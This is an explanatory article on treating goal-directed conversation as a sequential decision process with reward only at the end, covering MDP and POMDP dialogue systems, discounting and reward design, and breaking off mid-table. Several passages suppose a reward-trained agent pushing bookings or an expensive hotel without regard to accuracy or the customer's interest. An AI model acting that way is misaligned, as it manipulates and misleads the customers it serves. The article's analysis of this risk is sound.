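# Conversation as a Sequential Decision Process with Reward Only for the Outcome

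## The basic idea and where it came from

Researchers in machine learning often model a conversation with a purpose, such as booking a trip or negotiating a price, as a series of decisions with one reward at the end. One side chooses what to say, gets an answer, and chooses again. When the conversation ends, that side receives a score for the outcome, with no separate score for anything it said along the way.

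Suppose a computer program acts as a travel agent, and its only measure of success is whether the customer accepts a trip. A customer writes that they want a week away in October. The agent can immediately recommend a trip, such as a week of hiking in the mountains, or first ask what the customer enjoys. A recommendation might succeed on that turn, while a question can't, because it gives the customer nothing to accept. But if the customer answers "mostly food and museums, and my knees are bad", the agent can avoid recommending a hiking trip they would have turned down and suggest something more suitable. An agent that considered only the current turn would always recommend a trip, while one that considered the whole conversation would ask whenever the answer was likely to improve the recommendation enough.

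The example comes from *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023). The paper observed that chatbots of the time tended to offer a helpful-sounding but poorly informed guess when a good human agent would have asked a question.

The program is the *agent* and the customer is the *other party*. An *utterance* is one complete message from the agent, a *reply* is one complete message from the customer, and a *turn* is an utterance together with the reply that follows it. The agent chooses what to say using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible utterance given the conversation so far. Under one policy, for instance, the agent might open with a question nine times in ten and with a recommendation otherwise. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent did, here 1 if the customer accepts a trip and 0 if not.

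*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent holds many conversations and receives a reward for each, and training makes the choices that tended to come before high rewards more probable, so nobody has to write down the right thing to say. Lemon and Pietquin (2007), in *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two main features of the approach. The delay makes conversation difficult to learn from because when a customer says "yes" after six utterances, nothing indicates which of the six led to it.

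In recent systems the policy is a *language model*, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a whole message. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous amount of writing, which teaches it grammar, facts and how conversations usually go. The model is already a policy at this point, because multiplying the probabilities of an utterance's tokens gives the probability of the utterance. However, this first stage of training teaches the model to continue a conversation the way such conversations tend to continue, and doesn't favour utterances that lead to a booked trip.

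Developers then usually adjust the model to human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Hong and colleagues point out that the standard form of this procedure scores a single response and ignores the rest of the conversation. If the best recommendation depends on something the customer has not mentioned, the training favours the best available guess. A clarifying question can still win a comparison, but only if the judges recognise that it was useful.

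### Dialogue design as an optimisation problem

The sequential view of conversation is much older than chatbots. In the 1990s, engineers of telephone systems wrote the strategy by hand, deciding what the system should ask first, when it should confirm and when it should give up. In *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (1998) proposed treating this design work as an optimisation problem. The designer specifies what counts as a cost in a dialogue, and an algorithm looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost. They had first presented the idea in 1997, and Lemon and Pietquin credit them as the first to model dialogue between people and machines as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP is a standard mathematical model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

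Their smallest example was a system that only needs a date from the caller. The state records the values the system has for the day and the month, if any. The four actions are asking for the day, asking for the month, asking for the whole date, and closing the dialogue. The cost is a weighted sum of the dialogue's length, the number of wrong values and the number of values still missing at the end, and the designer sets the weights.

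Even this toy system has a real decision in it. Suppose that a question costs $w_i$ and a wrong value costs $w_e$. Suppose also that the speech recogniser gets each value wrong with probability $p_1$ when the caller says the whole date, and with a lower probability $p_2$ when the caller answers a specific question. One open question then has an expected cost of $w_i + 2p_1w_e$, and two specific questions have an expected cost of $2w_i + 2p_2w_e$. Asking twice is better when

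$$2(p_1 - p_2)\,w_e > w_i.$$

Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries a penalty of 10. If one open question leads to an error 30% of the time and a pair of narrower questions does so 10% of the time, the expected total penalties are 4 and 3, so the system should ask the pair. If a better recogniser cuts the open question's error rate to 15%, its expected penalty falls to 2.5, and the system should ask the open question instead. The choice follows from the penalties and error rates, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for when to split a question.

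*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) covers the larger test, an air travel information task. The state held the constraints the caller had given so far, such as origin and destination, and the flight database's results. The system could greet the caller with an open question, ask for another constraint, suggest dropping one, query the database, present flights, or close. The cost function combined the length of the dialogue, the number of database queries, the amount of data presented, and a penalty for ending without giving the caller anything.

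Learning this from live callers would have been slow. Lemon and Pietquin report that training runs of the period often needed tens of thousands of dialogues. So Levin and colleagues used their dialogue data to estimate a statistical model of how callers respond, then used reinforcement learning to train the system's strategy in conversations with this simulated caller.

The learned strategy began with the open greeting and then asked questions that narrowed the request. Once the request was specific enough, it queried the database. It loosened a constraint if no flight matched and asked for another if too many did, then presented the flights and closed. This was close to what several research groups had designed by hand. Since nobody had programmed the order of the steps, the resemblance is decent evidence that the method works. It is weaker evidence that the method could find a better strategy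 than an expert would, and the caller was only a rough model of a person. Other groups soon applied the approach to human callers, in NJFun and other systems.

### Goals the system cannot see

The MDP version assumes that the system knows what state it is in. Telephone systems of that era frequently misheard, so a system might fill a slot with "Boston" when the caller had said "Austin". In *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) instead defined the state as the user's intentions, which the robot could not observe and had to infer from noisy speech. This type of model is called a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Under the same noise, their POMDP system made fewer mistakes than an MDP system, and its policy adjusted automatically as the speech recognition got worse.

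Better speech recognition does not solve the problem because, as Lemon and Pietquin note, a system that heard every word perfectly would still face ambiguity about what the user wants. Similarly, the travel agent receives the customer's full message, but it doesn't mention the customer's bad knees.

Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) required a lot of computation, because choosing an action meant reasoning over all the things the user might want. In 2007, Lemon and Pietquin described their use in dialogue as limited for that reason. The approach later worked in public use, when the 2010 Spoken Dialogue Challenge tried several systems on a live bus-information line in Pittsburgh. The two POMDP systems did better than the hand-coded system when speech recognition was bad, though slightly worse when it was good.

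### From a menu of moves to free text

These systems picked from a short menu of moves, and other software turned the chosen move into words. Neural networks that write whole sentences arrived in the mid-2010s. They weren't limited to a menu, but they generated each line without accounting for where the conversation was going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) started from networks trained to predict the next line in film and television subtitles. These networks often produced lines like "I don't know", which fit almost any context and leave the other side with little to say. In one simulated conversation, the two sides kept telling each other "See you later".

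The remedy was to have two simulated agents talk to each other, for at most five messages, and to reward every message as it came. The reward was a weighted sum of three hand-made scores:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3.$$

The first score, $r_1$, measured ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull responses and used the original network to estimate how likely each was to follow the new message; the less likely they were, the higher the score. The second, $r_2$, went down when an agent's message resembled that agent's previous one. The third, $r_3$, measured coherence, using the probability of the message given the conversation and the probability of the preceding message given the new one. Without it, fluent nonsense could have scored well on the other two. Training then raised the expected total over the whole simulated conversation, so a message could also get credit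 for its effect on later scores.

Human judges compared the trained model with the network it started from. They only slightly preferred its single responses, which won 40% of comparisons and lost 36%, but they preferred its whole five-message conversations by 72% to 12%. The difference between these results is good early evidence for treating dialogue as a sequence, because judges could not see most of the improvement in a single response.

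The conversations also got longer, averaging 4.48 messages against 3.40. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because a conversation counted as over once an agent produced one of eight dull phrases, and $r_1$ had trained the agents to avoid provoking phrases of that kind.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that their agents could still fall into longer loops, asking each other's name and age over and over. They attributed this to how little of the conversation the model took into account. They also thought that no hand-made reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and wrote that the system would ideally get its rewards from people.

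A reward for the outcome avoids part of this difficulty, because checking whether the customer booked doesn't require a formula for good conversation. From about 2022, researchers applied this idea to large language models. Hong and colleagues cite work from that year by Verma and colleagues, who trained a system to negotiate using stored conversations between people. They also adopt a method that Snell and colleagues published the same year for training language models on stored conversations.

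Hong and colleagues then built the travel agent. GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time, wrote imaginary conversations between agents and customers, and a much smaller model learned from them with a reward only at the end of each conversation. In tests on 50 simulated customers, the small model's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 when it was told to act as a travel agent and gather information. Within 15 messages, counting both sides, the small model made the right recommendation 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 82% of the time. So the training mostly improved how well the agent asked questions before its first recommendation, and made little difference to whether it eventually made the right one.

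Recent papers use the same structure. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, train agents to call a food-delivery business's merchants and couriers and sign them up for promotions, with a reward of +1 if the person accepts and −1 if they refuse. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies nearly the same model to agents that use software tools. These agents get replies from a computer environment instead of a person, and they also receive a single reward when the interaction ends.

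### Three choices

The designer of such a system must decide what counts as the state, meaning the information the next choice can depend on. Levin and colleagues used a partly filled-in form, Li and colleagues used the last two messages, and Zhang and colleagues used the whole call so far.

They also have to decide what counts as one action. It can be a move from a fixed menu, as in the flight system, or a complete utterance, as in the recruitment calls. Hong and colleagues treat each token as an action, so one sentence from the travel agent involves a few dozen decisions.

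Designers also have to decide what the final reward measures. Zhang and colleagues reward the agent when the user says "yes". *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier paper on travel planning, counted a dialogue as successful only if it produced a travel plan and the agent's information satisfied the user's constraints. Neither reward measures whether the user enjoyed the trip. Acceptance is far easier to record than enjoyment, but an agent that learns from acceptance alone gets no reward for discouraging a customer from booking the wrong holiday.

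## States, utterances and replies

### The model turn by turn

In most recent work on language models, the state is the whole conversation so far. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for agents meant to bring about a result, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint.

Call the other party's messages $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the agent's utterances $a_1, a_2, \dots$. The other party opens, and after that the two sides alternate. When the agent chooses utterance number $t$, the state is

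$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t).$$

The agent samples its utterance $a_t$ from its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s_t)$. Then the other party replies. The model treats the reply as random too, with probabilities that depend on the conversation so far and on the new utterance:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The new state is the old one with both messages appended, $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$, and the agent chooses again. If the reply ends the conversation, because the customer has booked or hung up, the process moves to an *absorbing* state, $\bot$, and stays there. The absorbing state is a convention that lets the same definition cover conversations of different lengths.

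Suppose a customer opens by asking for a week away in October, which is $x_1$. The agent asks what they enjoy ($a_1$), and they answer that they like food and museums and have bad knees ($x_2$). The agent asks about their budget ($a_2$) and learns that it is 2,000 euros ($x_3$). It recommends Paris ($a_3$), but the customer went there last year ($x_4$). It recommends Vienna ($a_4$), and the customer accepts ($x_5$). The agent made its four choices in these states:

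$$\begin{aligned}
s_1 &= (x_1)\\
s_2 &= (x_1, a_1, x_2)\\
s_3 &= (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, x_3)\\
s_4 &= (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, x_3, a_3, x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The acceptance, $x_5$, then took the process to $\bot$. If $P_0$ is the distribution of opening messages, the probability of this exact conversation is

$$P_0(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{4} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Training changes only the $\pi$ terms, since the $P$ terms describe how customers behave. But the agent can influence which states it reaches. Customers who have said they like museums probably accept Vienna more often than customers in general, so the same recommendation is more likely to succeed in $s_4$ than in $s_1$. Nobody has a formula for $P$, and the agent learns about it only from the replies of people or of a program that imitates them.

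A reply can also include information other than words. In one version of the model, Jiang and colleagues pair each customer message with a signal that shows whether the desired outcome has happened, and the conversation ends as soon as it does. A travel agent's $x_t$ could similarly include the latest flight prices.

### Why the state is the whole history

The state in an MDP must contain everything useful for predicting the next state. The full history meets this *Markov* condition almost trivially, because it contains everything the agent has observed.

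Smaller states can easily fail the test. Suppose the state is only the customer's latest message, "yes". The customer might have agreed to a trip to Vienna or confirmed that they have bad knees, and their likely next message differs a lot between the two cases. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) make the same point about tokens in *LMRL Gym*, a set of eight text-based tasks for testing reinforcement learning methods. The process is Markov when the state is the full sequence of tokens so far, but not when it is only the latest token.

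The drawback of using the whole history is that the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Even if the agent had only ten possible utterances and the customer ten possible replies, far fewer than free text allows, each turn could go 100 ways and four turns could go 100 million ways.

This was a serious problem for older systems, which learned by counting. For NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the probability that an action in one state would lead to another state as the share of times it had done so. With full transcripts as states, nearly every count would have been zero or one. They called the full transcript an "obvious but impractical" choice of state.

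Their state instead had seven features:

- whether the system had greeted the caller
- which item it was working on (the activity, the place or the time of day)
- how confident the speech recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or rejected the value
- whether it had a value for the item
- how many times it had asked again
- whether it had last listened for a narrow or a wide range of answers
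- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

Only 62 combinations could occur. In 42 of them the system had a choice between two actions, such as confirming what it had heard or moving on, which gives $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The training data came from 54 people, each with six tasks to complete. This was enough data to learn a policy that completed more tasks than the system had during training.

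The seven features don't include what the caller asked for. NJFun stored "wineries" and "Lambertville" elsewhere for the database search, since the designers saw no reason for them to affect whether to confirm. The state also recorded earlier trouble as a single yes or no. While NJFun was asking about the place, a caller who had needed to repeat the activity looked the same as one whose activity the system never recognized. If the second caller is more likely to hang up, the process isn't quite Markov, and the estimated probabilities average over the two kinds of caller. Singh and colleagues accepted this kind of loss to get enough data for each state.

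A language model can use the whole history because it doesn't keep a separate count for each state, and what it learns in one conversation carries over to others with similar text. It can still generalise badly to a conversation unlike those it trained on.

### Tokens, utterances and strategies

If each token is an action, as in Hong and colleagues' travel agent, the state also includes any half-finished utterance. Adding a token to it is deterministic, even if the agent chooses the token at random, because nothing outside the agent affects the result. *From r to Q* (2024) writes this step as $f(s,a) = s \mid a$, where the bar means joining the two. For example, if the text ends with "Do you like" and the agent chooses "museums", the next state ends with "Do you like museums".

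An utterance ends when the agent chooses a special end-of-sequence token. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), which models a single response to a prompt, this token leads straight to an absorbing state. In the conversational version that Hong and colleagues use, the other party then replies, and the whole reply is added to the state. That reply is the only random part of the transition.

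So the state usually grows by one token, and occasionally by a block of text that the agent didn't write. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this unevenness makes training harder. Their method uses a *critic*, a network that predicts the remaining reward from a given state, and they think mixing the two kinds of step pushes the critic towards average predictions. They got better results with a critic that worked on whole turns, but they tested it on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, so this is only indirect evidence about conversations with people.

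Whole utterances have a different problem, which is the number of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 40-token utterances is

$$50{,}000^{40} = 5^{40} \times 10^{160} \approx 10^{188}.$$

Nearly all possible utterances are gibberish, and a language model gives them almost no probability. But there are still far too many sensible ones to list, so methods that need to compare every available action can't be used. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between using tokens and using utterances as actions. With tokens, the agent has to learn a very long series of choices from the reward, while with utterances the series is short but each step has an enormous set of options. In a four-turn conversation with 40 tokens per utterance, the agent makes 160 choices if the actions are tokens and four if they are utterances.

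Their solution is to use both. An outer MDP has one step per utterance, and each step contains a smaller MDP with one step per token, which ends at the end-of-sequence token. *ATPO* (2026) uses the same arrangement for medical consultations. The same language model is a policy at both levels because an utterance's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Only the training changes, particularly the points at which it estimates how well the conversation is going. The end of an utterance is a natural point for this because the other party usually responds only to a finished message. Similarly, in the text adventures of *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the game does nothing until the agent has completed a command such as "go south".

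If each utterance is an action, a one-turn conversation is what *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a *contextual bandit*, a single choice in a given situation that has no later choices to affect.

An action can also be a strategy, which can be worded in many ways. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a small *planner* that reads the conversation and picks a strategy from a list written by experts. The list had 11 strategies for haggling over a price, eight for emotional support and five for language tutoring. The system turns the chosen strategy into an instruction, and a large language model, which training leaves unchanged, writes the utterance. Over the eight turns allowed, a haggling planner has $11^8$, or about 214 million, possible sequences of strategies, far fewer than the number of ways to word a single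 utterance.

The cost is that the planner has no control over the wording. If it picks strategy $k$ and the language model writes utterance $u$ with probability $p(u \mid s_t, k)$, then the planner faces replies with probability

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, k) = \sum_u p(u \mid s_t, k)\,P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, u).$$

For the planner, whether the language model phrases a move tactfully or clumsily is a matter of chance. Training can teach the planner to make a counteroffer, but it can't teach the language model to word the counteroffer politely.

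Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, keep the list of strategies but also train the wording. Each action is a pair $(k_t, u_t)$, and one model chooses the strategy, then writes an utterance to carry it out. They compared a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way with Deng and colleagues' planner, which used the much stronger GPT-5.5 to write its utterances. On scales from 0 to 1, the smaller model scored 0.624 against 0.585 at emotional support, 0.460 against 0.430 at persuading people to donate, and 0.491 against 0.489 at haggling. Training the wording seems to have made up for using a weaker model. But there were only 100 test cases per task, so the donation result reflects a difference of three conversations, and the haggling scores are practically equal.

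For a four-turn conversation with 40 tokens per utterance, the options compare as follows.

| Action | Options at each choice | Number of choices | What the agent doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 50,000 | 160 | the reply, after the last token of each utterance |
| Utterance | about $10^{188}$ | 4 | the reply |
| Strategy | 5 to 11 | 4 | the wording and the reply |

### Facts the agent can't see

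Some facts that matter, such as the customer's bad knees, are missing from $s_1$. A POMDP puts them in its hidden state, which will be $w$ here to keep it apart from the conversation $s_t$. The agent can't see $w$, so it keeps a *belief* $b$, which gives each possible $w$ a probability. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o'$, the new belief is

$$b'(w') = \frac{P(o' \mid w', a)\,\sum_{w} P(w' \mid w, a)\,b(w)}{P(o' \mid b, a)}.$$

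The sum is the probability of the new hidden state before the agent takes the observation into account, given the ways the old state could have changed. The factor in front raises the probability of hidden states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

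For telephone systems, Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, splits the hidden state into the user's goal $g$, the user's latest action $u$ (what they really said, which the speech recogniser may have misheard) and a dialogue history $h$. The history here is the designer's short record of the call, such as whether the caller has confirmed a departure city. With some assumptions about what depends on what, the update becomes

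$$b'(g',u',h') = \eta\,P(o' \mid u') \sum_{g,u,h} P(g' \mid g,h,a)\,P(u' \mid g',h,a)\,P(h' \mid u',g',h,a)\,b(g,u,h),$$

where $\eta$ is one divided by the overall probability of the observation. Each of the other terms describes something that a designer can estimate separately. $P(o' \mid u')$ is how often the recogniser outputs $o'$ when the caller says $u'$. The terms inside the sum cover changes of mind, how callers with a given goal respond, and how the record of the call changes. Williams reports that a few hundred dialogues are generally enough to estimate them.

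Williams's small example has callers booking travel between three cities. Each hidden state combines one of six goals (three departure cities with two destinations each), one of 18 user actions, one of nine histories, and a marker for whether this is the first turn, which gives $6 \times 18 \times 9 \times 2 = 1{,}944$ states. Williams compared the POMDP with an MDP that kept only one guess about the caller's goal and replaced it whenever the recogniser produced something new. The POMDP's advantage grew as the recogniser made more mistakes.

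Part of the reason is that a belief can accumulate weak evidence. Suppose a conventional system ignores recognition results with confidence below 40%. If a caller says "Boston" twice and both results fall below that threshold, the system ignores both, whereas a system that tracks a belief raises the probability of Boston each time.

This calculation can be too large to do directly. Williams considers a task with four pieces of information, such as a city or a time, that can each take 1,000 values. There are then $10^{12}$ possible goals and about as many user actions, and a direct update takes on the order of $10^{48}$ steps. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews the shortcuts that made real systems possible. Some systems tracked only the most likely goals in detail. Others tracked each piece of information separately, which ignored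 some of the links between them, for instance that most of a town's restaurants are in its centre.

#### A hidden fact that stays fixed

In a typed conversation there are no recognition errors, and the transcript replaces the hand-made record $h$, which leaves only facts about the customer. Hong and colleagues represent these with a *hidden parameter* $z$, which covers things like the customer's interests and budget. Each customer has their own $z$, and it affects both how they reply and which trips count as a success. The reply now follows $P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z)$, and since $z$ stays the same for the whole conversation, the belief update shrinks to

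$$b_{t+1}(z) \propto P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z)\,b_t(z).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This is a special case of a POMDP, and it suits a customer whose tastes won't change over a ten-minute chat. It suits persuasion less well, because the aim there is to change what the other person thinks. The simulated users that Ma and colleagues built have a fixed profile, as well as beliefs, intentions and a mood that can change during the conversation. An attempt to influence them can change their beliefs, but a simple question does not. The agent sees only the dialogue and the task information that its role allows.

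#### Why the agent needs no explicit belief

The hidden-parameter model also shows how the turn-level model can do without hidden facts altogether. Averaging over what the customer might be like gives the reply probabilities from the start of this section:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_z P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z)\,b_t(z).$$

The belief $b_t$ depends only on the agent's starting belief and the messages since then, and $s_t$ contains all of those messages. A policy that uses $s_t$ can therefore compute $b_t$ and make the same choices as any policy that uses $b_t$. So keeping an explicit belief can't beat the best policy that uses the full history.

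That result concerns what is possible, and a trained language model may fall well short of it. Hong and colleagues rely on the model to infer $z$ implicitly from the conversation. The definition doesn't guarantee that the model will do this well, and it might fail to use the remark about bad knees even though the conversation includes it. An explicit belief is also easier to inspect, since a designer can see the probability the system assigns to each goal.

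The labels MDP and POMDP can be confusing in this literature. Abdulhai and colleagues call their model a POMDP but define its state as the history of tokens, while Deng and colleagues call theirs an MDP even though users have private facts that the planner can't see. Both policies choose an action based on the conversation so far, so checking a policy's input is more useful than checking the model's label.

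### Where the model breaks down

The argument for using the whole history assumes that the agent can read all of it. A language model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) accordingly defines a state as the contents of a window of $C$ tokens. If a conversation outgrows the window and the system drops the oldest messages, the state no longer contains the full history. The customer who mentioned their knees at the beginning then looks the same as one who never did, although the two will respond differently to a walking tour. Four turns about a holiday won't fill a modern window, but months of messages with a personal assistant might. A system can replace old messages with a summary, but then a person or a model has to decide what to keep, as NJFun's designers did.

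The definition also treats every conversation as independent of earlier ones. The opening message comes from $P_0$, and nothing that happens after $\bot$ counts. But a returning customer who let the agent talk them into an expensive hotel last year may be suspicious from the first message this year, and an agent with no record of that conversation can't tell why. Putting notes from earlier conversations into $x_1$ would supply the missing history, but the agent would still get its full reward for selling the hotel, however much distrust the sale caused later. To make the reward reflect that distrust, the designer would have to treat the whole relationship as one long conversation, with far fewer examples to learn from and a much longer wait for the result.

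The most basic assumption is that $P$ stays fixed while the agent's policy changes. The seller can still get annoyed, learn the buyer's budget or follow a plan within a single negotiation, because $P$ depends on everything said so far. The assumption fails when the seller's way of negotiating changes in response to the agent's policy.

Suppose a buying agent always opens at $60 and then offers the midpoint between $60 and the seller's asking price. Sellers who ask for $100 get $80. Once sellers work out the rule, perhaps from earlier sales or from each other, they ask for $140 and get $100. In the agent's data, the rule led to a price of $80, because those sellers had not yet worked it out.

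A situation like this is a *game*, in which both sides have policies and the best policy for each depends on the other's. *SPIRAL* (2025) extends the turn-level MDP to *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player's policy never changes, the game becomes an MDP for the other player, with the fixed policy serving as $P$. If both can change, there may be no single best policy to learn, so game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Haggling is usually not zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree on a price that would have suited them both.

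Much of the evidence for training conversational agents comes from the easier case, where the other party doesn't change. Jiang and colleagues tested their method in six negotiation tasks, each against a language model that stayed the same throughout training. They propose retraining on a new batch of real conversations after each release. This would let an agent catch up with sellers who had changed their approach, but each round would still prepare it for the sellers in the previous batch.

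## The reward at the end of the conversation

The travel agent gets a reward of 1 if the customer accepts a trip and 0 if not. In the middle of a conversation the reward is still unknown, so the agent needs a way to estimate how each possible utterance would affect it.

Let $s_T$ be the finished transcript, including the other party's last reply. A *terminal reward* is a number $r(s_T)$ that the agent receives once, when the conversation ends. The customer who went to Vienna accepted after four utterances, so $T = 5$ and $r(s_5) = 1$.

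### Return, value and the Bellman equation

An MDP can pay a reward $r_t$ after every turn. The *return* from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with later ones possibly reduced:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1-t}\, r_{T-1}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. If every reward but the last is zero, only the final term remains:

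$$G_t = \gamma^{T-1-t}\, r(s_T).$$

When $\gamma = 1$, every utterance in a conversation has the same return. The recommendation of Paris, which the customer turned down, gets a return of 1, and so does the recommendation of Vienna.

Nobody knows the return until the conversation is over, so the agent works with averages. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and the *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent first says $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

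$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no discounting, both are probabilities of success. If the reward is +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, a success probability of $p$ corresponds to a value of $2p - 1$.

The definition of the return implies that $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Averaging both sides over the possible replies gives a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of an utterance in terms of the values of the states it can lead to. When only the last reward can differ from zero, each reply contributes in one of two ways. A reply that ends the conversation contributes the terminal reward, and any other reply contributes the discounted value of the new state. If $X_{\text{end}}$ is the set of replies that end the conversation, then

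$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{end}}} P(x \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,x) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{x \notin X_{\text{end}}} P(x \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s,a,x).$$

Suppose the agent recommends Paris. The customer accepts 50% of the time, leaves 10% of the time and otherwise asks for one last suggestion, which they accept 60% of the time. Without discounting, recommending Paris is worth $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.74$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.716$, and with $\gamma = 0$ it is worth 0.5, because the second term disappears. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ is *myopic*, and gives no credit to an utterance that can't end the conversation successfully on that turn.

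The value $V^\pi$ of the next state is an average of Q-values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each utterance. Replacing this average with the highest Q-value gives the equation for the best possible policy. Singh and colleagues solved this equation for NJFun by starting with rough Q-values and updating them repeatedly until they stopped changing. This was practical because NJFun had only 62 states.

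### Terminal and outcome-only rewards

A terminal reward can still depend on every step of the conversation. Since the transcript contains all the utterances and replies, a designer could score each turn as it happens, keep the scores back, and pay the total at the end:

$$r(s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1}).$$

For example, a designer could add up Li and colleagues' scores for ease of answering, repetition and coherence and give the total as a single reward at the end. Halfway through the conversation, the agent's return would then include the points it had already scored as well as those still to come. The agent's next utterance can't change the points already scored, so the ranking of its possible utterances and the best policy stay the same.

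This works when the return is an undiscounted sum, as it is in *RUDDER* (2018), a method for learning from delayed rewards. With a discount, points from early turns would be worth less if they were awarded at the end. The argument also requires the full transcript. NJFun's seven features, for example, don't record enough about earlier turns to recover their scores.

*Outcome-only* is a stricter condition. Let $o(s_T)$ be the result of the conversation, such as "accepted" or "sold for \$90". A reward is outcome-only if it depends on the transcript only through that result:

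$$o(s_T) = o(s'_T) \;\Rightarrow\; r(s_T) = r(s'_T).$$

A reward of 1 for a booking is outcome-only. If the designer subtracts 0.05 for each question, the reward is still terminal, but it is no longer outcome-only, because two conversations that lead to the same booking can receive different rewards. The designer has to define the outcome beforehand, because if it could include the whole transcript, every terminal reward would be outcome-only.

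*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, argues for rewarding only outcomes. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose. On this view, the reward should express the designer's goal and leave the method open. This is convincing for chess, where the rules already exclude any method the designer would object to. In a conversation about booking a hotel, the customer usually cares whether the agent described the hotel accurately, and a reward for bookings doesn't measure that.

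### Discounting and the cost of a turn

Discounting gives an agent a reason to succeed quickly even when it is rewarded only for the outcome. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the agent receives a reward of 1 for succeeding on the fourth utterance, the return is 0.9 from the third utterance, 0.81 from the second and 0.729 from the first. If it succeeds on the tenth utterance instead, the return from the first is only 0.387.

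An agent may then accept a worse deal because it comes sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deal worth 0.8 on the second utterance has a return of 0.72 from the start, while a deal worth 1 on the fifth has a return of 0.656, so the agent should take the earlier deal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 0.79 and 0.96, so it should wait for the later one.

Jiang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$ in their six negotiation tasks, and their trained agents had shorter conversations. Since speed alone can raise a discounted return, they also checked the rewards without the discount. Those rewards rose in all six tasks, so the agents had learned to get better deals as well as faster ones.

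The discount has to match what counts as an action. If each token is an action, four utterances of 40 tokens make 160 steps, and a discount of 0.9 per token would reduce a final reward of 1 to about 0.00000005 at the first token. A discount of about 0.998 per token would reduce it to 0.729, the same value that a discount of 0.9 per utterance gives at the first utterance.

The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each turn. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that gets −1 for every step until it escapes. If it got only an undiscounted +1 at the exit, its return would be 1 whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. In a conversation with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.05 per utterance, a success on the fourth utterance is worth 0.8.

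Discounts and turn costs have similar effects on successful conversations but very different effects on failures. These are the returns from the first utterance:

| Reward scheme | Success on the 4th utterance | Failure on the 4th | Failure on the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
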